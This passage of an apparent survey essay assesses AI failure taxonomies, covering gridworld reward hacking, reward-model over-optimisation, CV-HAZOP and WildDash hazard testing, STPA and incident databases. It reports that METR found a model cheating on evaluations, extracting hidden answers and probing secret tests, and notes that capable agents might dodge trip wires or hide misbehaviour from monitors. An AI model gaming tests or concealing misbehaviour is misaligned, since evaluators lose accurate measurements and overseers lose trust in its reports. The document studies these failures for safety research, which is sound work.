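The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible score. These models did badly on both scores before training, but afterwards the two larger sizes reached about 22 visible points and about 0 hidden points in Boat Race. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 24 visible points by driving laps, so the visible score rewarded laps and shuffling back and forth about equally. A designer who compared these numbers would see that the objective was at fault.

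These experiments also allow a rough test of the 2016 sorting. If the objective is wrong, better learning shouldn't help. In Absent Supervisor, the researchers tried more precise feedback about which steps had earned the reward, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and more randomness. The models still took the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models found the shortcut first and never discovered the safe route. But the shortcut earns a higher score when the supervisor is away, so discovering the safe route wouldn't remove the incentive to take the shortcut, and the scoring itself has to change.

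Training is more likely to work when the objective is right, and in the distribution shift game it worked at every model size. It didn't work reliably in "Island Navigation", where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into water. Most of the models learned to head for the water, which ended the game early and avoided losing a point for each further step. The score was correct, since reaching the goal earned more points, but the models had learned a poor solution. Someone who saw only the traces could easily mistake this for reward hacking and waste time rewriting the score.

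### Six sources of reward hacking

Reward hacking is the best category for testing whether the 2016 list could predict anything. Amodei and colleagues forecast that it would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They also named six sources of reward hacking, which the table applies to an agent that writes software and is scored by automated tests. The questions in the right-hand column are not from the paper.

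| Source | Example in the paper | Question about the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes | Which parts of the program do the tests never run? |
| Complicated systems | An agent could run its own code from inside a video game | Could a bug in the test software let a wrong program pass? |
| Abstract rewards | A learned judge of success gives very high scores to odd inputs | If a model grades the code, what bad code does it like? |
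| Goodhart's law | A robot that earns reward for using bleach pours it down the drain | Does the score count something the agent can inflate, such as the number of tests? |
| Feedback loops | Popular adverts appear in larger type and so become more popular | Does the agent's code end up in the data that trains its grader? |
| Environmental embedding | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score | Can the agent write to the file that holds its score? |

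"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that reward hacks may have common causes, in response to the objection that each hack is one designer's mistake and the only advice is to write a better objective. If they do, a remedy for one cause should work in many systems, and a designer can look for the cause before she sees the failure. The paper's remedies include combining several rewards, capping the reward, isolating the agent from the part of the system that computes its score, and planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when the agent exploits them.

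Later collections of examples support the idea of common causes. DeepMind's Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call reward hacking "specification gaming" and compare it to a student copying homework answers instead of learning the material. Researchers have found examples in many kinds of environment and with many training methods. But these collections include only systems that gamed their specifications, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate from them without also counting the systems that could have done so and didn't.

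### Measuring over-optimisation

One of the six sources, Goodhart's law, has a formula. Under this law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Chatbot developers often encounter the problem because they train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores to improve the chatbot. The reward model only approximates people's preferences, so the answers get worse if developers train the chatbot too far towards high scores. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

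Measuring this with people would require a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90 per cent of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then improved a language model's answers according to a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

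They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's answers with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

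KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

The formulas for the gold score R use d, the square root of KL:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β come from fitting the formula to data. The α term is the benefit of moving towards answers the proxy scores highly, and the β term is the damage, which eventually outweighs the benefit.

The following curve for best-of-n uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

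| Answers per question (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best stopping point is d = α / 2β, which is 2 here, or about 147 answers. Someone who generated 60,000 answers per question would do about 400 times as much work as that and get a worse result than with 10 answers. The proxy's score keeps rising past the best stopping point, so a designer needs some independent ratings to find it. In principle, she could collect them at small values of d, fit α and β, and calculate where to stop.

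Gao and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation by choosing the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, and they rightly call this "a true advance prediction". No category in the taxonomies discussed so far had led to a numerical prediction of this kind.

Larger proxies also had a smaller β, so they did less damage at the same distance. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a designer can't use one method's stopping point for the other.

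### Which kind of Goodhart's law?

The researchers also connected their formula to the taxonomy of Manheim and Garrabrant, who divided Goodhart's law into four kinds in 2018. In the regressional kind, the proxy is the true score plus random noise, so choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for noise. If the noise and the true score are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true score only 1 point above average. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so a falling gold score must have another cause.

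Gao and colleagues think it is mostly the extremal kind, in which the answers have moved so far from the proxy's training data that its scores are no longer reliable. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, and the proxy still gives higher scores to longer answers when they are already too long. They interpret the β term as mainly extremal and part of the α term as regressional.

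If developers collect new ratings and retrain the reward model k times along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gain of βd log k. Retraining reduces the extremal damage but not the regressional loss. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining, which the researchers did not test.

The other two kinds are causal, where the proxy rewards something that merely accompanies quality, and adversarial, where the model manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to do the latter and that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

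Their formulas also describe averages over many questions. One question in the paper was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a negative gold score. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. So the gold model also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

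Later work supports the curve's rise and fall more strongly than its exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d fit about as well, so the logarithm may not be necessary. Correcting for answer length, in case models were exploiting it, didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

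*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a law for it, so a designer can't use their formulas to work out how many more ratings to buy. The same paper lists studies in which groups of reward models, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced the damage. Amodei and colleagues had suggested combining several rewards as one remedy in 2016.

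### The forecast ten years later

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests.

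| How METR treats cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The choice of estimate also affects how Sol compares with its competitors. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in documentation quoted by R&D World.

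This is good evidence for part of the 2016 forecast. Ten years on, reward hacking occurs in far more capable agents and is common enough to spoil a standard measurement. It is harder to establish whether it has become more common, as the paper predicted. METR believes that its prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat, and its reported rate includes only detected cheating. The forecast had no number or date, so almost any amount of cheating would have been compatible with it. The authors don't appear to have published a ten-year review of their list.

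The forecast also didn't identify which tasks a model would cheat on or how. METR's two examples fit the source "complicated systems", since a complicated test has more bugs to exploit. But predicting these particular cheats required knowing how METR stores source code and handles intermediate submissions. METR had written about reward hacking in frontier models a year earlier, and its tasks still contained these weaknesses. Çağatan and Zhao observe that researchers have discovered most of the recent cases only by probing finished models.

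Predicting the kind of failure was still useful. METR expected cheating, so it looked for cheating and had a rule for scoring it. Otherwise, it might have published a time horizon of over 270 hours. A designer of a coding agent can prepare in the same way by reading some traces of high-scoring runs and keeping a second measure that the agent can't see, like the hidden score in the gridworlds.

It may become harder to tell whether such measures work. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent could recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing subtler damage. METR has a similar worry about Sol's successors. It is somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see, and says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to hide it. A fall in detected cheating would then be ambiguous evidence about both the models and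 the forecast.

### Failures the list leaves out

Other critics object that the list directs attention to the wrong failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three of the five problems and compared each category with what investigators had found.

The examples for safe exploration are two fatal crashes, chosen because both companies were using cars on public roads to gather data for their software. In the Uber crash, the software classified a pedestrian as a false alarm. Uber had a way to check whether its test drivers were watching the road, but managers "rarely did so", and the NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture. In the 2016 Tesla crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time, but he relied on it too much and didn't intervene. In both cases the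 safety feature worked as designed, but the people responsible for using it failed to do so.

Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a hospital in Houston spent 62 million dollars over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from learning from patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journals. Its advice was often too general to help. When doctors began treating some lung cancers with a new drug because of a trial with only four lung cancer patients, Watson couldn't adapt its advice to so few cases. The programme ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

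Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with a lawsuit over film-viewing records that Netflix released for a competition to improve its recommendations. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treats side effects as something the designer overlooked. Raji and Dobbe reply that companies sometimes know about the harm and accept it because other people bear it. Improving the objective does not fix this when the objective already reflects what the company wants.

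These cases show that a category can fit an accident and still miss its main cause. They don't show how often that happens, because Raji and Dobbe picked only one or two cases for each category. Some cases also fit their categories only loosely. "Safe exploration" in the original paper concerns risky actions an agent takes in order to learn, but Uber's car wasn't trying out actions to learn from them when its software disregarded the pedestrian.

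Raji and other colleagues made a broader criticism in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that many AI systems in use don't work, while researchers and policymakers debate them as if they did. Their own taxonomy includes tasks that no system could do, ordinary engineering errors, and false claims by vendors. Someone who checks a product against the five problems of 2016 assumes that the task is possible and the product basically works, and so may never ask whether it should exist. Dobbe continued the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

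*Concrete Problems* anticipates some of the later criticism. It sets privacy aside from the start, which excludes the Netflix case. Its definition of accidents includes implementation errors, although none of the five problems is about them. It also says that remedies for side effects can't replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each system might fail. These qualifications are a reasonable defence of the paper, but they don't help a designer who never reads them and uses the five problems as a checklist.

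DeepMind's "assurance" category fits the crashes better, since it covers monitoring and control. But even this category might not have helped at Uber. A designer who asked whether anyone could monitor the drivers would have found that managers could, and would have had to ask separately how often they did.

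## Generating possible failures from a description of the system

Amodei and colleagues advised designers to think carefully about how each system might fail, but their five categories are not a procedure for doing so. Safety engineers have procedures in which an analyst lists the parts of a system, applies a fixed set of prompts to each part, and writes down the failures that come to mind. SHERPA does this with the steps of a person's task, and hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, does it with equipment. For a pipe, the analyst combines a property such as flow with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "reverse flow", she asks what could push the liquid backwards, what would happen then, and whether the pipe needs a valve to stop it.

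### CV-HAZOP step by step

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied this method to computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. Vision algorithms that scored well on public benchmarks often did badly outside them, and the researchers wanted to know what a good set of test images should contain.

They began by describing a vision system as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. Anything that loses information along the way is a hazard. The researchers then divided the system into seven parts: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described these parts with 52 parameters. The medium, for example, has five, including its transparency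 and the particles in it.

Their 17 guidewords include seven that every HAZOP uses ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than"). The other ten, such as "close" and "faster", concern space and time. Combining 52 parameters with 17 guidewords gives 884 prompts. For each prompt, several experts separately wrote down what it could mean, what would follow and which hazard could result, then compared their answers. Some prompts meant nothing (for example, "close" doesn't apply to a camera's electronics), and others had several meanings. The final list has 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that it took nine experts a year.

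The table applies three guidewords to one part, the light source. The meanings follow the published checklist, and the last two columns give examples for a driverless car's camera.

| Guideword and parameter | Meaning | Test image | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More, intensity | The light is stronger than expected and overexposes lit objects | A pedestrian in the glare of a low sun | A shorter exposure |
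| No, number | There is no light source, so the image is only sensor noise | An unlit road with the headlights off | Report the image as unusable and rely on another sensor |
| Temporal periodic, intensity | The light flickers 50 times a second | Successive frames of a traffic light that looks dark in some of them | An exposure that lasts a whole flicker |

Each entry is specific enough for someone to take the photograph. This is a big improvement on "distributional shifts" in Microsoft's list, which left the designer of the X-ray model to think of the possible shifts herself.

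The remedies can conflict, though. A light that flickers 50 times a second has a cycle of 20 milliseconds. An exposure of 1 millisecond might cope with the low sun, but it covers only a twentieth of the cycle, so a red light may appear to be off. Because the checklist has a separate entry for each hazard, the designer has to notice the conflict herself.

### Checking test images against the list

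Zendel and colleagues first used the list to examine test data for stereo vision, in which an algorithm works out distances from the differences between two cameras' images. Six experts went through the 947 entries, rejected 552 as irrelevant to the task and set aside 106 that nobody could check by looking at the images. They then searched three popular datasets for examples of the other 289.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
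|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI consists of street scenes, with blur and windscreen reflections that a laboratory would avoid, but it contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and multiple light sources, so an algorithm could do well on all of them without handling these effects.

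Finding gaps is useful only if the hazards cause errors. The experts therefore outlined the parts of the images that contained hazards, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on them. They counted a pixel as wrong if the algorithm's result was off by more than two pixels. For every combination of algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference.

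This is evidence that the experts could point to difficult places, but a doubled error rate can still mean weak prediction. Suppose an algorithm gets 10 per cent of all pixels wrong, but 20 per cent wrong in the hazard areas, which cover 10 per cent of the image. The hazard areas then contain a fifth of the errors (a hit rate of 0.2) and about 9 per cent of the correct pixels (a false alarm rate of 0.09). The sensitivity index is only (0.2 + 1 − 0.09) / 2, or about 0.56. Nobody can calculate the real figure from the paper, because the experts marked examples of each hazard, not every occurrence.

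There was also no comparison group of experts who marked difficult areas without the checklist. People who work on stereo vision know that a blank white wall causes trouble, because the algorithm has nothing to match between the two images. Some of the success may therefore come from general knowledge rather than the checklist, as with the novices who used SHERPA.

Different analysts could also read the same generic entry in quite different ways. In 2017, the group rewrote the list as 117 more precise entries for stereo vision. Five well-known datasets together contained clear examples of only 48 of them. Zendel (2023) says in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* that these datasets focus on mostly ideal conditions.

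### WildDash and the size of the effect

The six stereo algorithms were hand-written procedures. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) used the checklist in *WildDash* to test trained models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. They collected dashcam footage from around the world, chose frames that contained hazards, and rated each hazard in each frame as "none", "low" or "high".

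The researchers merged the entries into ten groups according to their effect on the image, because some hazards were too rare to test alone and others looked the same in a photograph. Blur, for instance, can come from movement or from a badly focused lens. Merging the entries made measurement possible but made it less clear which remedy to use, since a shorter exposure reduces motion blur but doesn't correct a badly focused lens.

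For each class, such as "car", the overlap score is the area where the model's answer and the correct answer agree, divided by the area that either covers. A model's overall score is the average over the classes, and a perfect score is 100. A model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset from central European cities, scored 63.8 on that dataset but 15.4 on WildDash's hidden test images. A model trained on a larger and more varied dataset scored 29.8 on the WildDash images.

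To measure a single hazard, the researchers compared the model's scores on frames where it was absent, slight and severe:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(low, none)

The larger model scored 32.2 on frames with no overexposure, 23.5 on frames with a little and 17.0 on frames with a lot. The impact is 1 − 17.0 / 32.2, or 0.47, so a lot of overexposure lowered the score by almost half. The paper prints the formula with "none" and "high" swapped, which would make this impact 0, but the version above matches the published results.

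The formula can never give a negative impact, even if a hazard does no harm, because "low" appears in both halves. The model scored higher on frames where something heavily covered or altered the road surface (32.8) than on frames with a normal surface (31.0), but the formula still gives this hazard an impact of 0.08. Small impact values may therefore be due to chance, especially as the benchmark had only 141 ordinary test images.

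Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the exercise with a much larger dataset, WildDash 2, and a harder task in which the model also has to separate individual cars and people. They added a significance test and trained the model further on a mixture of its original data and 3,618 WildDash 2 images. The table compares the losses from both papers.

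| Hazard | Loss in 2018 | Loss in 2022 | Loss in 2022 after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 47% | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| Underexposure | 34% | 28.4% | 11.0% |
| The car's own bonnet in view | 32% | 8.8%* | 6.3% |
| Blur | 17% | 22.6% | 15.5% |
| Lens distortion | 15% | 0.0%* | 0.0% |
| Dirty or reflecting windscreen | 12% | 28.7% | 26.3% |
| Unusual vehicles or people | 9% | 12.3%* | 6.1% |
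| Covered or altered road | 8% | 46.6% | 21.0% |
| Objects hidden by others | 5% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 3% | 30.0% | 14.8% |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level before the further training.

Seven of the ten groups did significant harm in 2022, so the experts were mostly right about what can go wrong. But the order of the hazards changed between 2018 and 2022. Road coverage and particles in the air went from among the least harmful to the two most harmful, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, where 1 would mean the same order. The model, task, measure and images had all changed, so the difference doesn't prove that either ranking was wrong. Still, a designer can't use one system's ranking to set priorities for another.

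The last column suggests that more training is a partial remedy. It more than halved the losses from poor light and road coverage but hardly changed the loss from the windscreen, where a better wiper might help more. Overall, the model's score rose from 37.6 to 42.2 on WildDash 2 and fell slightly, from 35.1 to 34.1, on its original dataset. Some of the gain may have come from training on more countries and more images rather than on the hazards, because no model received the same amount of extra data without the hazards.

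WildDash also includes "negative" tests, where a good system should report that it can't give an answer. The 2018 set had 15 of these, including an aquarium and a street scene turned upside down. Ordinary scoring discourages giving no answer, since only a guess can earn points. WildDash therefore accepts either a sensible label or "invalid".

These models are several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but work on the approach has continued. According to Zendel, the checklist had grown to 1,470 entries by 2023, and work had begun on a version for lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The group had also published 8,500 labelled railway scenes and trained software to find hazards in video, which cut the work of searching for some of them to about a tenth. WildDash still offers its benchmark online, with 4,256 public images. Industry guidance also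 covers hazards of this kind. ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 document on the safety of road vehicles, includes "triggering events" such as overexposure and bad weather.

### Graded corruptions

When a model fails on a difficult photograph, the cause is often unclear, since a foggy street may also be dark and full of lorries. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by damaging ordinary photographs. They applied each of 15 kinds of corruption, from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), at five levels of severity to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset for recognising objects. This turned "common corruption", a single entry in Microsoft's list, into 75 tests.

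A model's score on each corruption is the sum of its error rates over the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older model. The average score over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a standard model at the time, scored about 77. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Other researchers later applied the same 15 corruptions and five levels to object detection datasets, including street scenes.

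Such a test can show a designer the level of fog at which her model starts to fail, but only for simulated fog. She also needs to know whether a model that resists the listed corruptions will resist others. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked people not to train on the 15 test corruptions and provided four more for tuning models.

Their caution was justified, since Geirhos and colleagues (2018) had already found that models trained on one kind of distorted image could beat people on that distortion and still do very badly on another. Training on "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black or white, didn't even protect a model against a different kind of random noise. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) then chose new corruptions that looked unlike the original 15, and several training methods that had done well on the original benchmark did noticeably worse. But training on images repainted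 in various artistic styles improved object detectors across many types of corruption, although nobody had designed the styles to imitate the corruptions.

The gap between artificial damage and natural changes is even larger. Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial corruptions transferred little or not at all to natural differences between datasets. Zendel and colleagues collected real footage for WildDash 2 partly for this reason. A program can blur a photograph of Vienna more easily than it can turn it into a photograph of a market in Côte d'Ivoire.

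### Faults that developers make

A model can also fail because its developers made an ordinary mistake. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova et al., 2020) classifies such mistakes. It is based on an analysis of 1,059 items from the code-sharing site GitHub and the question site Stack Overflow, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, who described many faults not found in those items. The taxonomy has five main branches: the model, its inputs, the training process, the use of graphics processors, and calls to other software.

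Another 21 developers then checked the taxonomy in a survey. For each of 13 of the 15 categories they were asked about, at least half of the developers had experienced that kind of fault. This is good evidence that the faults are common, though it doesn't show that anyone could use the taxonomy to predict which faults a particular team will make.

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) found another use for it in *DeepCrime*. Their tool plants faults in a system to check whether the system's tests detect them, a technique called mutation testing. The researchers used three studies of real faults to derive 35 kinds to plant, and built 24 into the tool. It can, for example, mislabel some of the training images, remove part of the training data, or choose an unsuitable learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the parameters.

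The tool trains the correct and faulty versions several times each, because training is partly random, so even two correct versions can differ a little. If the faulty versions do significantly worse on the test set, the test set has detected the fault. In an invented example, a hospital plants 20 faults in its X-ray model. Its usual test images expose 8 of them, and a new set with more rare cases exposes 15. The 5 faults the new set missed can help the hospital decide what kind of images to add.

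This makes the taxonomy useful even though it can't predict where the next mistake will be. But the test set's grade depends on how closely the planted faults resemble future ones, and it could be misleading for the X-ray model's worst fault. If the test images come from the same department as the training images, a model that relies on how images from portable machines look may score well on all of them.

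### FMEA and STPA

Two other methods from safety engineering start from a description of the system. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst records how each component could fail, with the causes and effects, and usually rates the severity and likelihood of each failure. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method from MIT, looks for unsafe states of the whole system. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), STPA does not focus on reliability, component failures or likelihood.

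A system can cause harm even when every component works as intended. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes how an analyst can look for such failures using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first defines the losses she wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. She then draws a diagram of the system's controllers, the actions they take and the feedback they receive. Next she looks for ways each action could be unsafe, and finally works out what could cause those unsafe actions.

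STPA has four standard prompts for finding unsafe actions. The table applies them to the action "move off" for a driverless car that has stopped behind a school bus.

| Prompt | Unsafe result |
|---|---|
| The action doesn't happen | The car stays put after the lights go out and blocks the road |
| The action happens when it is unsafe | The car moves off while the lights are flashing |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves off before it has checked for children |
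| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The car stops halfway past the bus |

The second row is Waymo's 2025 failure. The first is close to the problem that Waymo's courtesy feature addressed, which was cars holding up buses. An analyst who sees both rows together might notice that preventing one failure can cause the other, and write a rule that waiting for the lights takes priority, as Waymo eventually did.

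Such a table is easy to fill in after a failure. Waymo's engineers knew that a car shouldn't pass a bus with flashing lights, because their cars stopped for such buses. The hard part was the last step of the procedure, finding a cause. STPA provides a place to record that the new prediction method could trigger the courtesy feature, but someone who knows about both still has to think of the connection.

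Researchers have applied both methods to machine learning, mostly in case studies. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) uses them to look for social and ethical risks in the development of a system that makes images from text. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that lists failure modes with their typical causes, the signals that reveal them and the controls that limit them. The list covers data, models, tools, people and organisations, and includes extra failures for agents, such as bad planning or poor communication between agents.

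The "signals" column is a sensible addition, since a designer who can't prevent a failure may still notice it. The entries for models are also more exact than Microsoft's. They include "shortcut learning", which is the right name for the X-ray model's fault, but a designer would still have to work out which shortcut to look for.

The most relevant recent study for agents is *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which concerns a tool that uses a large language model to carry out STPA. The researchers built the tool and then applied STPA to it. They treated the language model, the software that validates its output, a voting procedure, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call as five controllers. The four prompts led them to hazards including these:

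- nobody logs a call to the language model
- the tool attributes two documents to different versions of the model without telling anyone
- the model's written principles change between runs
- the tool emails a report while validation errors are still open
- someone tampers with the description of the system and so steers the analysis

Each hazard becomes a safety constraint. The fourth hazard, for example, becomes a rule that the gate must hold back a report until someone has resolved the errors. A hazard therefore leads to a remedy much more directly than a category like "excessive agency" does.

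The evidence that this method predicts real failures is weaker. The people who built the tool also chose its hazards, and a plausible hazard may never occur. A fair test would be to seal the list of hazards, run the tool for a year, and compare the list with the failures that occurred. Most of these hazards should be easy to count from the tool's records, though a call the tool didn't log would appear only in the records of whoever runs the model. SHERPA's supporters measured its accuracy through a similar comparison with pilots.

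Another difficulty is the method's cost, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls the "binding constraint" on its wider use, rather than its value. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* suggests that language models could take over the repetitive work. That may help, but a model can generate possible hazards much faster than people can judge them. An analyst who accepted them all would identify more of the real hazards but also more false ones.

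### A model has no list of steps

All these methods need a description of the system to apply the prompts to. A SHERPA analyst can list a pilot's steps, such as turning the speed knob and then checking the display. Nobody specified the steps by which a trained model decides that a shape is a pedestrian, so its designer can't list them. She can list the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, but "more" applied to the twelfth layer means only that some numbers are larger. She generally doesn't know what those numbers stand for, so she can't say what would happen on the road.

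*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) tries to narrow this gap with DeepSTPA, which describes how data passes through each stage of a model's development and extends the analysis down to the model's layers. The case studies include an automatic emergency brake that learned by trial and error. Describing the data stages seems more promising than analyzing the layers, because people choose and label the data and can describe how they did it. Applying "other than" to the labels might lead an analyst to ask whether two hospitals define pneumonia differently. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Introducing the ML FMEA*, that similarly applies FMEA to the process of developing a model.

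CV-HAZOP avoids most of the problem because six of its seven parts lie outside the algorithm. Similarly, the hazards in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* concern logs, versions, reports and inputs, so an analyst can find all of them without knowing how the language model works.

An agent that books flights has tools, permissions and a memory, so the analyst has more parts to examine than she would in an image classifier. If she applies the guide word "other than" to the prices that a search tool returns, she may think of prices in the wrong currency. She can test for this with a search that returns Canadian dollars, and fix it by attaching a currency to every price. But the agent also has to read two pages of conditions and judge whether a ticket is refundable. She has no list of steps for that judgement, so she can only vary the conditions and see when the agent gets it wrong. A trace doesn't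 solve this, because it records only one run and the agent may take different steps in the next.

Because it can be difficult to trace a learned system's error to its cause, WildDash uses statistics. If a model fails on significantly more of the images with a certain hazard, WildDash concludes that the model isn't robust against that hazard. This would work for the X-ray model. "Other than" applied to the X-ray machine would suggest testing images from portable machines, from other manufacturers' machines, and from many other conditions that may turn out to be harmless. The designer wouldn't have to know in advance which of these matter. She could compare how often the model raises false alarms on healthy lungs for each kind of machine, and the rate would be higher for portable ones.

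## Sorting past incidents and whether coders agree

The hospital could compare false alarms by type of machine because it knows which machine took each image. People who collect failures from many organisations usually know much less about each failure. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, most of them news articles, about harm involving AI systems. It treats all the reports of one event as a single incident. Coders read the reports and fill in the fields of one or more taxonomies.

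One of these taxonomies, Goals, Methods and Failures, records what the system was for, which technique it used and what went wrong technically. Another, from CSET, records who was harmed, the type of harm, and whether it resulted from an AI system's behaviour. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks described in other publications, but its causal taxonomy can also be applied to incidents. It classifies them by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

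Scott and Yampolskiy list an incident from China in which a system that tickets jaywalkers publicly shamed a woman after mistaking her photograph on the side of a bus for her. The last row of the table gives their codes for the incident, and the other rows apply the other taxonomies' definitions to it.

| Taxonomy | Coding of the incident |
|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Goal: identify jaywalkers. Method: face recognition. Failure: unknown, possibly no check that the face belonged to a person in the road |
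| CSET harm taxonomy | Intangible harm to one person, and a financial loss if she paid a fine |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by an AI system, unintentional, after deployment |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Emotional and financial harm to an individual, negligent, preventable with great difficulty, introduced during development |

None of the four rows contains a confirmed technical cause. A journalist can interview the woman and photograph the bus, but will rarely see the model, its training data or its logs. Goals, Methods and Failures allows for this by letting coders mark a technical failure as "potential" instead of "known". The cause of the school-bus failure was public only because Waymo had analysed its own software and had to report to a regulator.

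Different failures can look the same when their causes aren't recorded. Scott and Yampolskiy also list a Chinese driver who was ticketed for using his phone when he was scratching his face, and they give this incident the same codes as the jaywalking case. The MIT answers would be the same too. But the jaywalking system needs a way to tell people from pictures of people, while the phone-detection system probably needs more training images of drivers with a hand near their face.

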